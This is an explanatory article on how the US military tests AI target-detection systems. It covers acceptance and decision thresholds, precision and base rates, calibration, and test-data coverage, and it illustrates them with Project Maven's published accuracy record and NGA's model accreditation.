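# Test and evaluation metrics for military AI, and whether performance thresholds should be common or mission-specific

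## What military testers measure and what a threshold is

Military test and evaluation determines how equipment behaves and whether that is good enough. Crews collect evidence by flying the aircraft, firing the missile, or running the software on data new to it. Evaluators then compare that evidence with stated criteria. Armed forces now put AI systems through the same process, including software that picks out vehicles in aerial images, and report the results as numbers such as accuracy or the share of real targets found. To judge whether such a result is good enough, they need a threshold, the value that counts as sufficient. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has not settled whether one threshold should apply to every system of a kind or each mission should have its own.

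### Who tests, and what the results decide

The US military divides testing into developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers compare a system or its parts with the written specifications while the design can still change. US law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic conditions to determine whether typical military users could fight effectively with the equipment. The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, equates developmental testing with verification (the system meets its requirements) and operational testing with validation (the system does what its users need). A system can pass one and fail the other. For example, a vehicle detector might reach its specified range on a test site but be useless to a crew who cannot read its display on a rough road.

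The armed services do most of this testing themselves. Their test centres run developmental tests alongside the office that is buying the system, and an office under the Pentagon's research chief oversees them. Each service also has an independent organisation for operational tests, guided by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that dates from 1983. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). Former officials told the outlet that the office's second opinions might get worse, though safety might not suffer. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its list in 2025, according to a report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff said they had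 more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and they saw a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

Test results inform a series of formal decisions. A large programme passes three milestones: Milestone A begins maturing the technology, Milestone B starts full engineering development, and Milestone C sends the system into production. The programme must have a test strategy by Milestone A, and officials consider developmental and early operational test results at Milestone C. A section of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, bars the Pentagon from taking a major programme beyond low-rate production, the first small batches, until testers have completed initial operational testing. It does not set a passing score for that testing.

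For Air Force systems, the programme office writes a test and evaluation master plan that sets out the performance values, evaluation criteria and decision points, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). A system that fails developmental testing returns to its designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it goes back to developmental testing. Once a system passes both, the Air Force clears it for use by ordinary units, though it may take years to declare a complex weapon fully capable.

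### Minimum and desired values

Requirements for a defence system usually state two values, a threshold and an objective, for each important attribute. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains Pentagon buyers, gives the official definitions in *Value Adjusted Total Evaluated Price (VATEP)*. The threshold is the minimum acceptable value that the buyer considers achievable with the available money, time and technology at low to moderate risk. A system that falls below it is not effective or suitable in operation, or may be no improvement on existing equipment. The objective is a higher, desired value that would bring a significant operational gain, possibly at more risk. An older Department of Defense glossary adds that gains beyond the objective are not worth further spending. The two values can be the same where extra performance has no real use.

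The official definition of a threshold mixes need with feasibility. If a unit needs a detector that finds 95 percent of vehicles but industry can deliver only 80 percent at tolerable risk, the definition does not settle which figure goes into the requirement.

In the method DAU describes, the request for proposals states how much more the government will pay for measurable performance above the threshold. If the threshold is 80 percent of vehicles and the objective is 95 percent, the buyer might offer to pay a tenth more for a system that reaches the objective. Bidders then know whether the improvement is worth offering.

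The minimum may become less firm with AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, describes possible trade-offs in which a system falls short of one threshold, exceeds the objective on another attribute, and still succeeds in its mission. The department also advises against writing AI into a requirement, since using AI is a design choice. It is wary of requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", which leave unclear whether the comparison is with the average human or the best one, and whether it covers typical performance or the frequency of bad mistakes. People vary a great deal on the tasks that AI is likely to take over, so human performance is hard to use as a fixed baseline.

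The requirements documents that set these values are changing. In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force told requirements writers, in its *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), to stop drafting new documents in the formats of the Pentagon's old joint requirements system. New documents list "Minimum Viable Attributes", the performance the service wants in a first delivery, as a starting point for later versions. For urgent combat needs, the Air Force also lets the air commander in a theatre relax the operational test requirement so a less mature technology can reach the field sooner.

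### Why machine learning strains the practice

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote and a tester can read. Machine learning replaces those rules with a model, a mathematical function whose coefficients a computer adjusts as it works through many examples. A model for images may have hundreds of millions of coefficients, most with no meaning that a person could interpret. The model's behaviour comes from the data as much as from the code. The Department of Defense concludes that comprehensive testing of the traditional kind is no longer feasible for many AI components.

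If a radar detects an aircraft at 40 kilometres and again at 60 in testing, an engineer can reasonably assume that it works at 50. Testers have much less basis for such an assumption with a learned model, because a small change in the input can alter the output completely. The model's errors also do not follow a bell curve. The Department of Defense notes that extreme errors are not unusual in models that predict quantities, especially on inputs far from the centre of the data used to build them. A good average can therefore hide an unacceptable worst case. Developers can train for better worst cases, but this usually lowers average performance.

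A model in service will meet conditions that its training data lacked. Developers respond by retraining it, and the old test results then describe a model no longer in use. The two-phase sequence assumes that the design will stop changing. According to the National Academies, that sequence served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years but fails when applied to AI. Their committee found in 2023 that the department had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI, and one speaker told its members: "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E." The Pentagon has since issued the guidebook and a manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

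How much the updates matter depends on the job, and the Defense Science Board compared three. Software that recognises major combat vehicles needs few updates because tanks and sensors change slowly, and the board thought present methods generally adequate for testing it. Systems that suppress roadside bombs face an enemy who adapts, so new versions may be needed within days or hours. The board wanted automated tests for these, with a human tester reviewing the overall results. Electronic warfare systems that learn during an engagement change faster than any person can react, so testers can only check beforehand the limits on inputs and outputs and an alarm for data unlike anything in training. A single pass mark earned before fielding therefore means a good deal for vehicle recognition software but rather little for electronic warfare systems that learn during an engagement.

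### The data behind a score

A score for a learned model means little unless the reader knows which data produced it. Developers use training data to fit the model's coefficients. They use validation data to compare versions of the model and to decide when to stop training. (This sense of "validation" is unrelated to the Defense Science Board's.) They don't use test data for either step, so the final score reflects performance on inputs new to the model. Government testers make their own assessment with an independent test dataset, which the developer never receives.

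Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled images. The Department of Defense says it is common practice to set aside 10 to 30 percent for testing. The team sets aside 2,000, keeping 1,000 for its own final test and leaving the other 1,000 with government testers. It splits the remaining 8,000 into five equal groups, trains on four (6,400 images) and checks the result on the fifth (1,600), repeating this until each group has been used once for checking. After choosing a version, the team trains it on all 8,000 images and runs its final test.

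The separation guards against a model that has in effect memorised its examples and a developer who keeps adjusting until the test score looks right, but not against a poor collection of images. If all 10,000 images show desert in summer, so do the independent 1,000, and a high score on them is little evidence of how the model will perform in snow. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to check the size, coverage and representativeness of each portion, and expects them to insist on the authority to accredit the independent data.

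### From a confusion matrix to a score

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts each result from a yes-or-no model into one of four boxes. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 images, 100 contain an enemy vehicle.

| | Model output: vehicle | Model output: no vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| No vehicle present | 198 false positives | 9,702 true negatives |

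The usual measures are different fractions of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (80 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.8 percent.
- Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds: 80 / (80 + 20), or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real vehicles: 80 / (80 + 198), or 28.8 percent.
- The false-positive rate is the share of vehicle-free images that set off a false alarm: 198 / (198 + 9,702), or 2 percent.

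All four figures describe the same model on the same day. A supplier could advertise it as "98 percent accurate" while an analyst checking its alerts finds that seven in ten are wrong.

Accuracy is misleading here because vehicles are rare. A program that answered "no vehicle" for every image would be 99 percent accurate, better than the working detector, but would find no vehicles. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is coming. The model is 99.99999 percent accurate, which implies one attack in ten million cases, but it is useless. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it never predicts an attack.

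Rarity affects precision as well. The share of real targets among the things a model examines is the base rate, and precision follows from it together with the recall and the false-positive rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The 28.8 percent precision above assumes 80 percent recall, a 2 percent false positive rate, and vehicles in one of every hundred images. If half the test images had contained vehicles, the same model's precision would have been 97.6 percent. Over territory where one image in a thousand contains a vehicle, its precision drops to about 4 percent. Anyone quoting a precision figure from a test therefore needs to know how the share of images containing vehicles in that test compares with the share in the field.

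Some evaluators combine precision and recall into one number, most often the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean and treats them as equally important. A model with 90 percent recall and 50 percent precision gets the same F1 score as one with 50 percent recall and 90 percent precision, though the second model misses half the targets. The Department of Defense observes that for most real missions, decision makers would prefer one of these models to the other. It also points out that precision and recall both leave out true negatives, which is a mistake when the mission includes correctly leaving some things alone.

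### Two meanings of threshold

A detector of this kind does not really produce a yes or a no. It produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and somebody chooses the score above which an output counts as a detection. That cut-off is the decision threshold. Moving it trades misses against false alarms, as these invented results for the same model and the same 10,000 images show:

| Decision threshold | Vehicles found (of 100) | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
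|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 990 | 95% | 8.8% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 198 | 80% | 28.8% | 97.8% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 75% | 99.4% |

Engineers often plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with recall on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate on the horizontal.

An acceptance threshold, by contrast, is the minimum measured performance at which a force may buy a system, field it or keep it in use. Requirements documents use "threshold" in this sense. Suppose the Army will accept a detector only if it finds at least 75 percent of vehicles. The same model passes with a decision threshold of 0.5 but fails with one of 0.8.

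The acceptance threshold and the decision threshold interact. If a requirement sets only an acceptance threshold of 90 percent recall, a supplier can meet it by lowering the decision threshold to 0.2, which leaves the user with 990 false alarms. A usable requirement has to limit both kinds of error, or state the decision threshold at which the limit applies. It also has to allow for chance. Finding 80 vehicles out of 100 is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true recall anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent, so this test would not show with that confidence that true recall is at least 75 percent. Because targets are rare in this test, its 10,000 images provide only 100 observations for estimating recall.

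### Coverage, robustness and drift

Every figure so far describes performance on one collection of data. Test-data coverage is how much of the range of conditions expected in use that collection represents. Testers can count the terrains, seasons or sensor angles in the data and look for missing combinations, and researchers have formulas for doing this systematically.

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when something changes its input, such as fog, a dirty lens or paint applied by an adversary. Testers measure it by deliberately altering inputs and recording how far the scores fall. The Department of Defense says that how large a fall is tolerable depends on the application.

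Drift is change over time in a model's inputs or in the relation between those inputs and the correct answers. Measuring it helps testers judge whether earlier test results still apply. Drift can occur when an enemy repaints its trucks or when the system moves to a new theatre. Testers usually look for it by statistically comparing recent inputs with the data used to build and test the model, which requires equipment that records those inputs in the field.

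### Common or mission-specific

Testers need an acceptance threshold before they can use any of these measures to decide whether a system passes, and there are two main views on how to set one. A common threshold applies to all systems of a kind, whatever the mission. For instance, every vehicle detector would have to find 85 percent of vehicles on a standard test. The case for it is that buyers and commanders could compare systems across programmes, and no single programme could lower the threshold when its own schedule slipped. A mission-specific threshold is based on one use, its conditions and the consequences of its errors. The case for it is that a false alarm wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time when counting trucks but may cause deaths when a gun crew receives it. The Department of Defense writes that model quality "makes sense only in the context of the model's mission set".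 A middle position, the risk-tiered threshold, groups uses by the consequences of their errors and sets one threshold for each group.

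## How Project Maven's target detection has been measured

Project Maven is the US military's best-known programme for finding possible targets with AI. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 because it was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. In one example from Bateman and Manson's podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the interviewee, Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that Maven's budget is classified and that the programme has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests.

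The detectors have been used over desert, jungle, snow and sea, and their published accuracy ranges from 10 to about 80 percent. That range is so wide that it is hard to say what a single acceptance threshold for "Maven" would apply to.

### From drone video to targeting

Maven's detectors are computer vision models that find the objects they were built to recognise in an image or video frame and label each one, for instance as a person or a vehicle. Building one model might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book.

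The first users were special operations troops in Somalia, who found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until late 2021, wanted a digital map in addition to labels on a video feed, so that a user could click a white dot and get its coordinates for a strike. The software company Palantir built the map, which became the Maven Smart System. The system combines the detections with other sources, such as intercepted signals.

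OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which an AI program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps agreed with the suggestion, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the corps' use of the system and found that the corps matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. That result reflects the combined performance of soldiers, software and procedures, so a unit could achieve it with a mediocre detector if its people caught the errors quickly.

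Maven's first large operational use was in Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find what the Americans called "points of interest" and passed them to Ukrainian forces. The corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

The system now reaches most of the US military. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped. Language models in the system sped up the work, but the computer vision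 models detected the targets.

These totals measure pace and leave out how many detections were wrong and how many real targets the detectors missed. Officials cite them as evidence that Maven works.

### Published accuracy figures

Most accuracy figures for Maven have reached the public through journalists, usually without the test size or false alarm rate. The earliest figures are from December 2017, when the team tried its software on video from a small drone in the Middle East. After a few days, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. After a little over a week and several software updates, it did so about 80 percent of the time. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the 80 percent figure from Defense One.

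The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Livingstone (2026) cited this comparison in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. Manson gave further figures by terrain in a 2026 interview with The Wire China.

| Time and place | Conditions | Published result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017, Middle East | People, vehicles and building types in drone video | About 80% correct | Trajectory Magazine |
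| Early use in Somalia | Drone video for special operations | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, date not given | Dusty, yellow ground | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, date not given | Green background, different objects | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | Snow, Russian tanks, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Published in 2024 | Overall | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Livingstone |
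| Published in 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Livingstone |

These figures do not form a trend, because they probably do not all measure the same thing. The first two rows could both be true of the same software, even though they seem to conflict. If a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also raises 120 false alarms, its recall is 80 percent, but only 40 percent of its alerts are correct. Reporters could publish very different numbers for that detector depending on which measure they asked about.

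The human comparison, as reported, also lacks a false-alarm rate for either side. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no human baseline, and that team members thought the comparison unfair because software can search far more ground than people can. They had a point. Suppose 10,000 images contain 1,000 vehicles, evenly spread, and a team of analysts has time for 1,000 images. If the analysts find 84 percent of the vehicles in those images, they find 84. A detector that finds 60 percent of the vehicles in all 10,000 images finds 600. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many false alarms the detector also produces and who has time to check them.

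The drops in scores in the Philippines and Ukraine are the most useful part of the record for setting a threshold. Models that had become good enough in the desert failed in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or much else, in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the models. Scores began to recover, but this took time.

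The Afghan model would therefore have met a pass mark of 60 percent, but a commander in the Philippines would have learned nothing useful from that result. Waiting for retraining is hardest in the opening days of a war, and Manson calls it "mission-critical" to have algorithms already adjusted to the terrain and the enemy's weapons.

Ships have also been difficult to detect accurately. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson writes that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the algorithms run on boats with a single camera, where a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking. Testing these models on clean images would miss this problem, which is partly caused by the boat.

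The figures that have come out since 2024 mostly describe earlier years. For recent operations the public has strike counts, but *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms have aided in Iraq and Syria since December 2017 is classified. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's introduction in Somalia reduced harm. This is weak evidence in either direction, because without the number of aided strikes an outsider can hardly separate the software's effect from everything else that changed in those campaigns.

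One strike in the investigation illustrates a limit of the scores, which don't measure whether a detected vehicle is a legitimate target. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and injured a third, named Barakat, who lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

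If Barakat's account is right, the detection was a true positive for "vehicle" and a false positive for "enemy vehicle". A test that scores only the "vehicle" label would count it as a success. The people working with the detector judged that the vehicle was an enemy one, and object-recognition accuracy does not measure how well they make that judgement.

### The Air Force detector that was wrong and confident

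A model's confidence can also be a misleading measure of its reliability. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first worked with one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile, then had to look for several missiles using a different sensor's views from almost directly overhead. In the second case it was correct about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent.

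Simpson blamed the training data, which had too few images of the kind the program then had to interpret. But the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear from the published account which change lowered performance. A better experiment would vary them one at a time. Livingstone later described the 25 percent as a result "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test of an experimental program.

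The gap between 25 percent accuracy and 90 percent confidence is a calibration failure. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among detections that it scores at 0.9, for example, about nine in ten should be real. Testers can check this by grouping a model's outputs by score and counting the correct ones in each group. Among 200 detections scored at 0.9, a user would expect about 20 errors, but at the accuracy Simpson reported there would be about 150.

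Calibration is separate from accuracy. A detector that is right 25 percent of the time and reports 25 percent confidence could still be useful for deciding where to point a better sensor. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022) warn in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* that confidence scores often go unverified and that developers must validate them before deployment. Simpson's case suggests that this validation should also cover the conditions of use, because a detector might have passed a calibration check on oblique images of single missiles and still reported unreliable confidence once the angle changed.

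The usual remedy is more varied training data. Developers of self-driving cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and street lights, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get, so researchers increasingly add synthetic images generated from real ones.

### Accrediting imagery models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other imagery for the US military and intelligence services, manages the development of Maven's computer vision. In August 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models, called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. His reason was the requirement for positive identification, which means establishing what an object is before acting on it. He told reporters that a bad model could end with the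 United States apologising for a mistake, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). NGA hoped the scheme would eventually lead to the same standards for everyone in the Department of Defense who develops these models.

NGA (2024) wrote that accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures. According to SpaceNews, the scheme's goals also included guidelines for judging the performance and accuracy of models, but NGA's announcement sets no minimum score. An assessor would ask how a developer chose its test data and whether the tests were sound, but would leave others to decide whether 80 percent recall is enough.

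By May 2026 the pilot had led to a wider "accreditation campaign". ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reported that NGA was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process, and that those that succeeded could gain an advantage in bidding for government contracts. Accredited models count as vetted for operational use.

A common process without a common pass mark is a sensible way to start, because a buyer comparing two suppliers at least knows that both tested their models in a defensible way. But a busy unit could easily take "accredited" to mean that a model is accurate where the unit is operating. Maven's models would have needed an accreditation that named the terrain and sensors it covered, and a new review after each retraining. NGA is also in the awkward position of accrediting models while managing the production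 of Maven's, so the independence of its test data matters a good deal.

Test scores also depend on the labels that people attach to images, and Maven's early labellers were inconsistent. Service members who volunteered for the work sometimes got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the imagery. If 5 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector scores about 95 percent, and one that has learned the labellers' mistakes may score higher. NGA put more than $700 million into a call for data labelling in 2024, including for Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024).

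Outside analysts doubt that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate AI is keeping up. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argued that the department lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argued that the Pentagon has removed barriers to adopting AI without building a matching capacity to evaluate it. They are mainly concerned with language models, but Maven's record suggests that the Pentagon had not solved the problem for older image detectors either.

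### One detector, two base rates

Even with good labels and honest procedures, precision depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, better than anything in Maven's published record. It is run on 100,000 objects in open country, where 1 in 1,000 is a target, and on another 100,000 around an enemy assembly area, where 1 in 10 is.

| | Open country | Assembly area |
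|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 10,000 |
| Targets found (95%) | 95 | 9,500 |
| Other objects | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| False alarms (1%) | 999 | 900 |
| Precision | 95 / 1,094 = about 9% | 9,500 / 10,400 = about 91% |

Eleven in twelve of the detector's alerts are false in open country and one in twelve near the assembly area.

A detection multiplies the odds that an object is a target by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. In open country the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 95 to 999, a probability of about 9 percent. Near the assembly area they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 95 to 9, or about 91 percent. The results differ because the starting probability is much lower in open country, while the detection raises the odds by the same factor in both places.

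Better recall would barely raise precision in open country. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, even a detector that found every target would have a precision of only 9.1 percent. Reaching 90 percent precision there without improving recall would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 9,500. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the detector on about 28,500 target-free objects and see no false alarms.

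This detector could pass or fail an acceptance threshold of "90 percent precision" depending on how many targets the testers put in the test set. Testers have good reason to include many, because collecting enough real targets at natural frequencies is slow. Setting thresholds for recall and the false-positive rate instead avoids this problem, and a mission planner can then calculate precision from the expected base rate. But the calculation assumes that both rates stay the same from one place to another, and Maven's experience in the Philippines and Ukraine suggests that they may not.

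### From the cost of errors to a decision threshold

Even when the false-positive rate and the base rate are known, someone still has to choose the decision threshold. Turri and colleagues describe two uses of a detector that spots vehicles from overhead. In reconnaissance, a short mission under time pressure, false positives are the greater concern because they could overwhelm a user who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, false negatives matter more because there is more time to check alerts and a missed incident could have serious consequences. They ask teams to justify the threshold they use, and decision theory offers a way to do so.

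Let p be the probability that an object is a real target. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, meaning action on something that is not a target, and C_FN the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × C_FN

Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

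Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so the rule is to act if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In a search for missile launchers, acting on a detection may just mean asking an analyst to look at a picture. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 0.05, so the system should flag an object even when it is probably not a launcher. If a false alarm is 50 times as bad as a miss when nominating a target for a strike, the threshold is 50 / (50 + 1), or about 0.98. One detector could serve both purposes with a different threshold for each.

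Choosing a threshold this way requires comparing the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a miss, and people will object to that with good reason. A commander may refuse to say how many missed launchers are as bad as one dead family. But any threshold implies an answer, because a threshold t makes sense only if a false alarm is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. Somebody who sets 0.9 for strike nominations is treating a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed target, even if nobody wrote that down. Stating the ratio at least lets lawyers and commanders debate it.

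The rule also works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If a false alarm does five times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is about 0.83, so a user acts when a recogniser like Simpson's outputs 0.90. But if the true probability is 0.25, acting has an expected harm of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, against 0.25 for holding back. The overconfident score has led the user to the option with 15 times the expected harm. In the search with a threshold of 0.05, the same error would not have changed the decision, since 0.25 and 0.90 are both above it, so the calibration required also depends on the use.

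A detector's calibration also becomes unreliable when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector is calibrated near the assembly area, where 1 object in 10 is a target, and gives an object a probability of 0.98. In open country, an object with the same appearance has odds 111 times lower, so its real probability is about 0.31. A fixed cut-off of 0.98 would therefore pass objects that are probably harmless. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but in a war they will often have to guess it.

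High thresholds also take a lot of testing to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 98 percent of a system's nominations are real targets, testers would need about 150 nominations without a mistake. If the force decided that a wrongful strike was 1,000 times as bad as a miss, the threshold would rise to 99.9 percent, and testers would need about 3,000 nominations without a mistake.

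Another simplification is to treat every false alarm as equally harmful. The first alert of the hour takes an analyst a few seconds, but the five-hundredth may push a real target off the bottom of the list, the overload that Turri and colleagues describe in reconnaissance. A search threshold of 0.05 may therefore be right for a quiet sector but far too low for a busy one with the same staff.

Military planners already reason in roughly this way about the sea. People have argued to Manson that a wartime force could mark off an area of the Pacific, give civilian ships time to leave, and treat whatever remained as hostile. It could then use an algorithm that detects ships but can't identify them, as Bateman and Manson discuss. Fewer civilians would lower the expected harm from an error, and a higher share of hostile ships would raise precision. The same algorithm would be unacceptable in a city.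 It would also be dangerous at sea if the force's own ships were in the area, or if a fishing boat had missed the warning.

In Maven, a person is supposed to review detections between the low threshold for searching and the high one for striking. In the open-country example, the detector produced 95 real detections and 999 false alarms. An analyst who confirms 95 percent of the real ones and rejects 90 percent of the false ones raises precision from 9 to about 47 percent. To reach 98 percent, the analyst would have to reject about 99.8 percent of the false alarms, using other sensors or more time. One officer in Manson's book described the review in practice as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Accepting every detection would leave precision at 9 percent. According to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026), the ability to cross-check is eroding as the pace of targeting rises.

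## Measuring test-data coverage with satellite images of aircraft

Maven's users found the gaps in its training images only after taking the models to the Philippines and Ukraine. A measure of test-data coverage lets testers look for such gaps before a mission. Researchers from three universities in Virginia and from NIST, the US standards agency, developed one and tried it on a model that was trained to detect aircraft in southern California and then applied to northern California.

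### Counting combinations

The measure comes from conventional software testing. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reports that most software failures occur when a few inputs, usually six or fewer, take particular values together. Testers can therefore find most faults by trying every combination of values for each pair of inputs, each triple and so on, without trying every combination of all the inputs. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes spacecraft software with 82 settings and 7,489 tests. Its engineers had not planned the tests around combinations, but they had tried every possible combination of values for 82 percent of the pairs of settings. Nobody knows how the software handles the untried combinations, so a large untried share may mean a substantial remaining risk.

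For images, the inputs are conditions such as terrain, which testers call factors. Each factor has a few values, such as desert or jungle. The t-way coverage of a dataset is the share of possible combinations of t values that it contains:

t-way coverage = combinations of t values present in the dataset / all valid combinations of t values

Suppose a force cares about three terrains, two seasons, two sensors and two camouflage states. With t = 2, there are 30 combinations to look for:

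| Factors | Pairs of values |
|---|---|
| Terrain and season | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Terrain and sensor | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Terrain and camouflage | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Season and sensor | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Season and camouflage | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Sensor and camouflage | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Total | 30 |

A test set that lacks only desert in winter contains 29 of the 30 pairs, or about 97 percent. That score should not reassure a unit about to deploy to a desert in winter, because no image in the test shows those conditions. The percentage also depends on t. The same test set contains at most 40 of the 44 possible triples (91 percent) and 20 of the 24 complete combinations (83 percent).

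A test set can achieve full coverage with little evidence about some conditions. Six well-chosen images, one for each terrain in each season, can include all 30 pairs, but only one of them would show a desert in winter.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a second measure, set-difference coverage, which compares two datasets. The source is usually the training data and the target is data from the place of use:

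set-difference coverage = combinations in the target that are absent from the source / combinations in the target

Despite the name, a low value is good. Zero means the source contains every combination in the target, and one means it contains none.

A serious gap in coverage can produce only a small set difference. In a desert winter mission with both sensors and both camouflage states, the images contain 13 different pairs. If the source lacks only the pair of desert and winter, the set difference is 1/13, or about 8 percent, even though every mission image contains that pair. Testers should therefore also count the images that contain a missing pair.

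### From southern to northern California

In October 2020, Cody, Adams and colleagues presented an experiment with satellite images from California in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. They used about 22,000 images from the south of the state and 10,000 from the north, each labelled "plane" or "no plane". They trained a neural network on 90 percent of the southern images, kept the rest for validation, and tested the network on the northern images.

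The images came without notes on weather or terrain, so the researchers computed factors from the pixels. They took the average and variance of six colour properties (red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness), which gave 12 statistics, and sorted the values of each into three bins. They paired every bin with each of the two labels, for 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.

| | Southern images | Northern images |
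|---|---|---|
| Combinations present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Of these, absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

All eight combinations found only in the north involved aircraft. Four were aircraft in dark images, and the other four were aircraft in images with strongly varying colour or brightness. A detector trained on the southern images had no examples of aircraft under those conditions.

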